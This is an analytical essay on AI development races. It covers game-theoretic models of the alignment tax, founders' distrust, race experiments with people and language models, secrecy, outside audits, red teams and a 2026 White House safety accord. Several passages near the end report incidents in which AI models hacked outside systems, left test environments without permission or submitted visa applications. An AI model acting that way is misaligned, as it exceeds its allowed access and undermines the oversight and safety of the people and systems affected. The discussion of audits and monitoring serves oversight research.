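In another invented example, the alignment tax is zero. Two developers are equally likely to win, and each would value a good outcome at 10 whoever achieved it. Accidents and misuse are still possible, so each system has a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster. A developer can hurry by releasing its system before governments and users are ready. That raises its chance of winning to 60 percent and the chance that its own system ends in disaster to 10 percent. The table shows the value a developer expects from each choice, given its opinion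 of its rival.

| Opinion of the rival | Value of the rival's victory | If it doesn't hurry | If it hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| As careful as itself | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 40 percent chance of disaster | 6 | 7.75 | 7.8 |
| Sure to misuse its AI disastrously | 0 | 4.75 | 5.4 |

The developer hurries if it values its rival's victory at less than 6.5. If each developer thinks the other has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster, both hurry, and their chances of winning are even again. If both were wrong about the other, hurrying has only doubled the danger from 5 to 10 percent, even though alignment was free.

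In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, this fear is part of enmity. It does no harm once the alignment tax is zero, but only because teams in the model have no way to speed up except by being less safe.

### Fear among the founders

Several of today's leading developers began with this kind of fear. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, which collects emails made public through a lawsuit between the two men. A month later Altman proposed that the project that became OpenAI should aim to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

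In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then the best-known company working toward AGI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". In February 2016 he told his OpenAI colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and that they needed a strong sense of urgency. That may be sensible business advice, but if every developer follows it, each will think the race is closer than it is.

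By 2017 the founders also feared one another. OpenAI (2024) published an email in which Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the founders, told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They added that the control Musk was demanding over OpenAI could let him become a dictator himself. They also told Altman in the email that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

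Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives a similar reason for its existence. In a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, Anthropic calls building a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier rather than those who care less about it. Kouteiheika is unconvinced, pointing to Anthropic's work with the US military, and thinks the real risk is that the rich and powerful will monopolize AI. Others may not trust a developer to be careful just because it considers itself so.

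These documents are better evidence of what the founders told one another than of why they acted. The parties to a lawsuit had reasons to choose the emails they released, and OpenAI published its selection to argue that Musk had wanted control. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* suspected that without these worries about Google, Musk would have found some other reason to build AGI himself. People who want to lead an important project may easily believe that nobody else can be trusted with it.

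The founders also saw the danger of racing. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to make clear that it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". OpenAI's Charter followed a few months later, but its promise to stop competing and start helping covered only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". The promise gave OpenAI no reason to stop racing against a leader it distrusted, and its founders believed Google was such a leader.

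### China and the language of a race

Similar arguments apply between countries, where distrust is often greater. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought this might be another reason for OpenAI to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from nonprofit to company to government project.

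In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake in a race to AGI with China. The same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a US-led coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, describes the contest between the United States and China as "genuinely first-past-the-post". If that is right, lowering the alignment tax for both countries will not reassure either of them, since each fears what the other would do with a system that works.

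Others think that calling AI development a race is itself dangerous. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They warn of corner-cutting on safety and governance, and of a greater chance of conflict. They also consider what researchers can do about these risks, and how other descriptions of AI development might encourage collaboration. CNAS (2019), a national security think tank in Washington, makes the stronger claim that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will lead everyone to rush to deploy unsafe systems, rather than that the country will fall behind.

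The two-developer game shows how words alone might keep a race going. When *a* is 0.20, a developer is careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 83 percent likely to be careful too. Suppose it starts at 90 percent, and a year of speeches about an all-out race lowers its estimate to 70 percent. The developer becomes careless, although neither the technology nor the rival has changed. If *a* had been 0.10, the speeches would have made no difference. A small tax therefore protects against rhetoric that makes rivals seem careless, but it protects less against rhetoric about dictatorship or conquest, which makes a rival's victory seem unbearable.

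Analysts can also contribute to the problem by assuming that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues usually make this assumption to study a pessimistic case, but they warn that it can be self-fulfilling. They recommend correcting people who overestimate how much rivals' interests conflict, or who focus only on who is ahead and ignore what everyone could gain.

### When the fear is justified

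Distrust can also be correct. Some developers probably are more careful than others, and some governments would use a powerful AI to oppress their own people or threaten their neighbors. If such a government is close to building one, other countries will not make it harmless by speaking of it with more trust. If a careful developer steps aside, a worse one may build the AI first. Altman argued this way in 2015, and the reasoning holds if nobody can stop AI and the developers really do differ.

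The more dangerous a rival might be, the less sure a developer needs to be of that danger to justify hurrying. In the example with free alignment, suppose the developer doesn't know whether its rival has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster or is as careful as itself. Hurrying lowers the total risk by only half a percentage point if the rival is dangerous but raises it by 3 points if the rival is careful, so the developer should hurry only if it is at least 86 percent sure that the rival is dangerous. If it fears instead that the rival would certainly misuse its AI disastrously, being 32 percent sure is enough. This may be why people who fear a dictatorship can favor racing even when they concede that they might be wrong about their rival.

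The argument also requires that winning stops the rival. If the rival completes an equally powerful system six months later, the winner has six months to prevent whatever it feared. Winning would stop the rival in a race with a finish line, where the loser could never catch up, but in a perpetual race the rival gets its system anyway, perhaps sooner because everyone was hurrying.

OpenAI's founding did not remove Google from the race. Another commenter on the email collection argues that the founding greatly intensified the race, because DeepMind had previously had no real competition. That might be unfair, since other companies could have entered the field without OpenAI. Still, the drawbacks of trying to put a careful developer in front include the extra competitor and the chance that other people will later distrust that developer and found their own.

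### People in a simulated race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people respond to a rival's choices in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps.

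Choosing Unsafe also earned more points each round. Two Safe players received 1 point each, and two Unsafe players received 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player received 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment, for a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and it fell in proportion for a winner who had chosen Unsafe less often.

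| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices, from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Domingos and Han had registered a prediction in advance that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but participants did not. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. After seeing the first results, Domingos and Han added the 10 percent treatment, in which people chose Unsafe significantly more often.

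The clearest pattern came from an unplanned analysis. Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when their opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that means about a 70 percent chance of choosing Unsafe instead of 50. This resembles the spiral of distrust that Askell and colleagues describe, although the data cannot establish that the opponent's move caused the response.

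The result in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often, mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. This pattern was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). The rules may also explain part of the pattern. Only winners faced a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe and earn more each round without risk.

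The rules also strongly rewarded occasional Unsafe choices. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win outright and could expect about 99 points, even with a maximum risk of 90 percent. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe. Many Unsafe choices could therefore have come from calculating expected points rather than from fear of the other player. Domingos and Han asked participants what they had expected of their competitor only in a survey at the end, so the experiment neither varied trust nor tracked it from round to round.

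A setback in this game hurt only the player who suffered it, but the disasters people fear from an AI race would hurt everyone. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment had no comparison group without competition. It is better evidence about how people respond to a rival's visible moves than about how much competition adds to the danger.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 players from each model with 340 of the human participants over the first five rounds.

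| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Players with similar averages could behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its opponent's last move did little to predict its next one. That move accounted for 7 percent of the weight in a statistical model of its choices, compared with 48 percent for humans and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. People varied much more. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to group similar players and found 11 patterns of play, though about 13 percent of players, including half of the GPT-5.4-nano players, fitted none of them. Humans appeared in every pattern,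 while all the Claude Opus 5 players fell into two.

Instructions had a large effect on the models' choices. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they were playing had one of six levels of risk tolerance. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The rates in the table therefore reflect how these models responded to one particular prompt, and are poor evidence of any settled attitude to safety.

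Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the OpenAI models, and found no steady rise or fall in Unsafe choices as the number of players grew. Those results are weak evidence about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

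Neither study varied the alignment tax. In both, a player who always chose Safe needed 50 percent more rounds to cover the same distance as one who always chose Unsafe, which happens to match Yudkowsky's estimate of the extra time a careful AI project needs. Reducing an Unsafe move from 1.5 steps to 1.05 would have cut that to 5 percent, but one such move could still have decided the race, because a player ahead by any margin took the whole prize. The players could also see after every round exactly how far their rival had come and how much risk it had taken, which AI developers usually can't.

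## Secrecy between developers

Developers in a race have reasons to hide their methods and their progress. If one hides a safety method that makes the alignment tax small, its rivals may still face a large one. If it hides its progress, its rivals have to guess how much time they have for safety work. Models of AI races give conflicting results on whether this guessing makes a disaster more likely.

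### When only one developer has the method

Suppose that in Armstrong's race model a new method cuts the alignment tax from 1 to 0.1, but only one of two teams has it. The teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and each team considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. The leader can then reach a safety level equal to its lead divided by its own tax, regardless of its rival's tax. If the leader has the method, it takes every precaution. If only the runner-up has it, the leader still wins, and the risk of disaster is 80 percent, the same as if neither team had the method.

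The runner-up has no reason to share the method with a rival, because it gains nothing if the rival succeeds. If there were less enmity, it would have a reason to share, though it might also hope to win by keeping the method to itself.

In this model, the leader can safely withhold the method from its rivals only because the leader always wins and no other system does any harm. If a rival without the method wins three races in ten and its system fails half the time, the total risk is at least 15 percent, however careful the leader is. Systems that finish second can cause disasters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to let the loser's precautions affect the risk. In a race without luck between two rivals who do not know their own capabilities, with enmity 0.9 and µ = 1.44, the paper's formula gives a risk of 20 percent if only the winner's precautions matter and 56 percent if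 both sides' precautions matter equally. The risk is higher in the second case because each team gets less protection from its own care. A low tax therefore has to reach every developer that might build a dangerous system.

### Which methods spread

Developers publish many safety methods. OpenAI described how it trained InstructGPT, and Anthropic published the design and running costs of its classifiers. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*, the startup Thinking Machines explained how it tested Inkling, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Four outside organizations tested the model. To find out the worst that users could do with it, the company also trained versions to comply with harmful requests, and it reported that these versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking.

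Nick Bostrom expected safety work to be fairly open. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) also points out that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a company that forbids publishing may lose good staff.

Publishing a method spares other developers most of the work of discovering it, but they still have to apply and test it. For example, the linear probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers reads numbers inside a particular model, so another developer would have to train its own.

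Outsiders cannot tell how many safety methods companies withhold, because companies seldom announce that they are keeping a method secret. A company loses little by sharing a method that only makes models safer, and it gains some protection from rivals' accidents. Incentives suggest that companies are more likely to withhold a method that also makes models more useful, because publishing it would help rivals compete. InstructGPT's training method had both effects, since customers preferred the result. A negative alignment tax therefore gives a developer reason both to adopt a method and to hide it. Some safety evidence also reveals how a model works. For example, meeting Redwood Research's request for data on how design affects the readability of reasoning might require companies to disclose designs that rivals would like to copy.

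Fear of misuse is another reason for secrecy. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) notes that OpenAI kept GPT-3's source code private for this reason, but that Meta later released the code of a model built to replicate GPT-3. Withholding a method may therefore only delay its spread.

A leading developer could also share its methods with rivals in exchange for their restraint. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states with nuclear weapons shared civilian nuclear technology with states that promised not to seek them. Stafford and Trager (2022) use this bargain as a starting point for studying future technology races.

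### What rivals know about one another

Knowing more about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. They thought the first case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers can measure their models' capabilities, so the other two cases seem more relevant.

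The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with full enmity and µ = 1, derived from the strategies in the paper with the alignment tax *t* added. Halving the tax has the same effect as doubling µ.

| What each team knows | *t* = 1 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.25 | *t* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% | 8% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 23% | 10% |

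A leader with a capability of 0.6 and a tax of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6 if it doesn't know its rival's capability, which leaves a 40 percent risk. If it learns that the rival's capability is only 0.1, it takes every precaution. If it learns that the rival is at 0.5, it cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80 percent. Information therefore lowers the risk when rivals are far apart and raises it when they are close. With a tax of 0.1, this leader would take every precaution in all three situations.

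On average, a race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, so a dangerous winner is possible only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams take risks if their capabilities are close. Reducing the alignment tax makes a race safer in both cases, but it helps more when capabilities are private. Halving an already small tax then cuts the risk to about a quarter, compared with about half when capabilities are public.

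Friendlier rivals can benefit from openness. For two teams with enmity *e*, and µ/*t* of at least 1 + *e*, publicity is more dangerous than privacy when

µ/*t* > ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²)/(3*e*).

If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, private capabilities are safer than public ones when the tax is below 0.6. With a tax of 1, the risk is 42 percent if capabilities are public and 56 percent if they are private. With a tax of 0.1, it is 5 percent if they are public and 1 percent if they are private. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in some situations and keep it secret in others, but they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

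### Luck and earlier races

These results depend on the better team always winning. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck, they found that public information is the more dangerous kind only in highly decisive races. In their example, with µ = 1.44, enmity 0.9 and a full unit of safety still subtracting a full point, it becomes the more dangerous kind at a decisiveness of about 6, where a team 0.1 points ahead wins about 65 percent of the time. As luck matters more, rivals become more careful, and they do so faster when they can see each other.

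Emery and colleagues applied this to AI. Developers may reduce the danger by hiding how well they are doing if progress comes predictably from more data and computing power, but sharing that information is safer if nobody knows which approach will work. Luck also makes it less clear how a small alignment tax changes the value of secrecy. Lowering the tax makes differences in capability larger relative to the tax, which favors hiding them. But it also means a team gains less by cutting corners, as in a less decisive race, which favors openness.

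Some historical races fit the pattern. Before 1957 the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite program but underestimated it and gave its own low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried and launched a satellite four months later. The missile race shows what can happen when a state wrongly believes it is far behind. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was well ahead. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had built 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals.

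Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. They mostly show how fast states built weapons, not how much safety those states gave up. Khrushchev's boast was false, and a true account of Soviet missiles might have slowed the American program.

### Hidden progress and agreements to slow down

In these models, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what its rival does later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies firms that can react to each other. When the danger is moderate, each firm keeps pace with safety research because it expects the other to start racing if it doesn't.

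Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its new system. A firm that abandons the agreed pace can race unseen for the length of the lag. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead it can keep. Fudenberg and Koh found that if the danger is low enough, firms will not keep to the agreed pace at any lag, and if it is high enough, they can do so however long the lag is. At intermediate levels of danger, they can do so only up to a maximum lag.

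That maximum depends heavily on how fast safety research moves. In the earlier example, with α = 2, β = 1, a danger λ of 0.3 and a discount rate of 3, the maximum lag is about 0.10 units of time if safety research moves at 75 percent of the firms' top speed. At 80 percent it is about 0.31, and at 90 percent pacing remains possible at any lag. The unit of time is arbitrary, but a small improvement in the speed of safety research can make secrecy much less of an obstacle. Cheaper alignment would help in this way only if it let safety research keep up with more capable systems.

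In an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (*Racing to Ruin*, 2026), firms can stop developing for good, but each learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both firms may race until disaster is certain. If it is short, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop only after seeing the other stop.

A small increase in transparency can even do harm. Suppose each firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational and not a firm that never stops. If news travels slightly faster, a firm loses little by waiting for proof, which can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Even faster news restores that equilibrium. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Clark concludes that a slowdown would need both shared information about progress and tools to verify it.

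The disagreement with Armstrong's model is smaller than it looks, because rivals use the information for different purposes. A team that can't influence its rival uses it to judge how close the race is and decide how much safety to give up, while firms that want to slow down together use it to catch a rival that breaks its word. Disclosing progress is thus most useful when developers have an understanding to slow down and can respond if one of them breaks it.

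### Publishing everything at once

Gan considered a much more radical form of openness, in which every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. Everyone then works from the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead, and moving faster no longer improves a developer's chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research also advances every other developer's system. A developer deciding whether to speed up must therefore weigh the whole danger against the benefit of arriving sooner, as it would under a common rule.

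In Gan's example, this cuts the share of computing power they devote to research from 50 to 0.06 percent, while removing only the reward for arriving first would leave it at 0.33 percent. The reason to race disappears even though the alignment tax does not change.

Gan has three reservations about applying this to real developers:

- If they publish late, they keep a head start. By Gan's figures, a three-month head start on two level rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 39 percent.
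- If they keep some research private, they regain a reason to speed up.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

Each developer would also be tempted to hold back its best findings while reading everyone else's, so complete openness would itself need an enforced rule.

Bostrom was more worried about the effects of openness. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A team that then spends six months on a safety method may lose the lead to a less careful one, so openness can make a given alignment tax harder to accept.

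Bostrom also saw advantages in openness, such as making it less likely that a small group will monopolize AI. Preventing such a monopoly was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for founding OpenAI. But Bostrom doubted that having many AI systems would keep any one of them under control, since systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw.

Gan and Bostrom can both be right. If developers publish everything immediately, none of them gains by being faster. Partial publication narrows the gap between them, but one can still finish first, and close rivals with a prize to win are most likely to cut corners on safety.

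### What to share, and with whom

Even safety researchers have long disagreed about the right mix of openness and secrecy, as Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI*. The effects of openness depend largely on what a developer discloses. Publishing a safety method lowers the alignment tax for everyone who can use it, and Bostrom considered openness about safety plausibly good. Developers may respond by going faster, but withholding the method makes the eventual winner of the race more likely to lack it. Publishing a capability method helps those behind catch up, so unless every developer publishes everything at once, it tends to shorten the lead that a careful developer could use for safety work. Disclosing how far a system has progressed doesn't show rivals how to build it, but it can alarm a close competitor or reassure a partner in a slowdown.

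A paper on a new safety method may also describe the model it was tested on, how well that model performs and how its developer trained it. The developer could publish the method without these details.

Progress reports can also be private. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could work inside companies and track their unreleased systems. The evaluator would only have to tell rivals whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, not how its best model works.

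## Outside audits and shared tests

A company's internal evaluator can reassure rivals only if they have good reason to believe the evaluator. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposes ways for AI developers to earn that trust. The report has 59 authors from companies, universities and policy groups, and one question it addresses is how a developer can verify that its competitors will follow best practices instead of cutting corners.

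### Claims that outsiders can check

By 2020 more than 80 AI organizations had published ethical principles, but outsiders usually couldn't tell whether a company was following its own. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make *verifiable claims*, statements that could be shown false and that people can assess with evidence and arguments. "We tested this model for six weeks before anyone outside the company used it" is verifiable because test records and release dates could contradict it, whereas almost nothing a company does would disprove "We take safety seriously."

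"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposes three kinds of mechanisms. Institutional mechanisms change people's incentives or let others see what they are doing. Software mechanisms, such as logs of a system's development and use, provide evidence about a particular system. Hardware mechanisms, such as precise measurement of computing power, concern the chips. Among the institutional mechanisms, the paper examines third-party audits, red teams, bounties and incident sharing most closely. It warns that some important claims can't be verified at all, and that governments and standards bodies still have to give developers reasons to act in the public interest.

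### How reliable an audit must be

Developers have legitimate reasons to hide trade secrets, personal data and methods that criminals could misuse, but the same secrecy lets them avoid scrutiny. A third-party auditor is independent of the developer, examines this material under secure conditions and reports whether the developer's claims are accurate. The auditor might check how thoroughly a company tested a system, or where its training data came from.

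An auditor can also find things that no test of a finished model would reveal. In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the company's models hacked outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that executives had dismissed the warnings. An auditor who read the company's emails and interviewed its staff might have learned of them in time. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that employees have safe ways to raise concerns.

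A rival who distrusts the developer also has to ask how often the auditor would clear a careless company. The two-developer game from the discussion of mistrust gives a rough answer. The alignment tax in that game, *a*, is the chance of winning that a developer gives up by being careful when its rival is careless. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to be careful, and the auditor clears 95 percent of careful companies and a fraction *q* of careless ones. A clean report then raises the developer's estimate to

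0.57/(0.57 + 0.4 × *q*).

The table shows how confident the developer must be before being careful is its best choice, and the largest *q* at which a clean report makes it that confident.

| Alignment tax, *a* | Confidence needed | Share of careless companies the auditor can clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 70% | 61% |
| 0.20 | 83% | 28% |
| 0.21 | 95% | 7% |

If the alignment tax is below 0.15, the developer is careful whatever its rival does, so no audit is needed. At 0.19, even a lax auditor is enough to keep it careful, but at 0.21 the auditor has to catch 93 percent of careless companies. Above about 0.21, the developer won't be careful even if it completely trusts its rival to be. So a lower tax and a better audit can partly substitute for each other.

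An honest audit can also confirm a developer's fears about a rival. If the auditor clears only 20 percent of careless companies and the rival fails, the developer's estimate that the rival is careful drops from 60 to about 9 percent. At a tax of 0.18, the developer needs 56 percent confidence in the rival to be careful itself, so the failed audit makes it switch from careful to careless.

Who learns the result matters as much as what the auditor found. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of audit:

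- an independent body with government backing and the power to punish;
- an audit within government, involving several agencies;
- a private expert organization, or a group of them;
- an internal audit, after which the company publishes some of the results.

A distrustful rival should find an audit least convincing when the company chooses what to publish. If everyone knows the audit has finished, the company's silence can suggest a bad report, since it would want to show a good one. But if nobody knows when the audit is due to end, a rival can't tell whether the report is bad or just unfinished.

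Auditors can fail too. Brundage and colleagues write that companies in financial accounting prefer credible auditors, so an auditor has a reputation to protect. They also consider licensing auditors, but doubt that one license could cover so many methods and uses of AI. Someone also has to pay for audits. One option they discuss is a *regulatory market*, in which a government sets the level of safety an industry must reach and private organizations compete to design and run the oversight.

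Brundage later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI, and led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 paper that estimated what audits would cost. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A rival who suspects deception would want the highest level, which also requires the most access to company secrets.

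### Red teams, bounties and incident reports

A *red team* looks for weaknesses in a system by using an attacker's methods. Any weakness it finds is real, but the system may still have weaknesses if it finds none. Usually only the developer learns the details. Outsiders may hear that a company has a red team, but Brundage and colleagues think having one is worth something only if the team is effective and the company really uses it.

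One proposal is a shared community of red teamers from different organizations. Small companies could then use experts they couldn't afford alone, and members could warn the whole industry about common kinds of attack. If everyone adopts the same approach, however, a weakness it overlooks may go unnoticed everywhere. A rival with its own people on such a team would have firsthand evidence, which is more convincing than a press release. But the developers with the most to gain from sharing often compete most fiercely, as with self-driving cars, and so have the strongest reasons to keep a rival's staff away from an unreleased system.

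A *bounty* is a payment to outsiders who find and report a fault. Software companies have paid many millions of dollars for reports of security bugs, and Brundage and colleagues proposed extending the practice to bias and safety. Bounty hunters generally see only what the company lets them use, so they can show that a released product has a fault but learn little about how the company decides what to release. There may also be too few of them to provide much assurance, and a badly designed bounty can direct effort to the wrong problems. If the company keeps the reports private, other outsiders don't learn what the hunters found.

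A generous bounty could still be a useful signal to rivals. A careless company has more reason not to offer one, since it would have to pay for more serious faults. But a rival mostly worried about the developer's next model would learn little from a bounty on the current one.

*Incident sharing* means publishing cases in which a system did something undesired or unexpected that caused harm or could have. Others learn from a reported incident, but the company that reports it damages its own reputation. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that a neutral organization collect reports in confidence and remove the names. This reduces the damage to the company's reputation, but it also hides whose system failed, which is what a distrustful rival most wants to know.

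*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents under their own names in 2026, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models left a test environment and accessed outside systems without permission. Such disclosures are evidence that a company looks for problems and admits some of what it finds, but they don't establish that it has admitted everything. A company that reports nothing may be safer than the others, or it may not be looking for problems.

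Disclosure can also be expensive. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If lawsuits mostly follow voluntary reports, companies will report less.

A government can counter this by requiring reports from everyone. In October 2026 President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). (Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence".) Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force's first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. Reports to a government reassure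 a rival only if the government shares what it learns or the rival trusts it to act.

### Rivals and governments as testers

A developer that doesn't trust an auditor might prefer to test its rival's model itself. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well aligned as its own models on most tests, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts.

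These results are unusually credible because each company had a commercial reason to look for faults in the other's work. A competitor's failure to find a serious problem is stronger evidence than a clean result from a tester the developer chose. Publishing criticism of each other also gave the companies some experience of repeated dealings, which Askell and colleagues argued can build trust between competitors.

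But both companies tested released models, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out in August. Neither could see what the other was training, how it made safety decisions or how fast it was progressing. For such tests to settle fears about its next system, a company would have to share much more, and rivals who exchange secret plans may break competition law. Brundage and colleagues advise companies to agree beforehand on exactly what they may share.

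Government testers can see unreleased models without competing to sell their own. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra found a fault that OpenAI's own, fairly similar test had not revealed. OpenAI published the unfavorable result, so other companies could learn about the fault.

The United States created a voluntary framework for government testing in 2026. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that developers can give national security agencies access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities for up to 30 days before release. The government can't approve or block a launch.

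The review causes no delay if it takes place while the company finishes other preparations. If the model is otherwise ready, a company that waits could lose a month to a rival that doesn't. In Gan's model of three developers, a month's head start on two rivals that are level with each other raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 35 percent. The advantage is small, but a developer unsure whether its rivals will wait may still resent giving it to them.

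How much a rival learns also depends on whether the agencies share their findings, and warnings about hacking methods are often dangerous to publish. Another American company might be satisfied to know that the government had examined the model. But a Chinese developer would have little reason to trust US security agencies, and might worry about what else they planned to do with a model that is good at hacking.

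### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six American companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The signatories agreed to create "four layers of controls and audits" but set no dates. On December 3, officials from the task force met the companies and agreed on the first deadlines. By then, SpaceX had absorbed xAI, and the White House listed SpaceX instead.

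The first three columns of the table follow Mascellino's account of the accord, and the dates come from Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

| Layer | Who acts | What they promise to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Plan and timetable by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
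| 2 | An internal team | Check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Formed by December 31, 2026 |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
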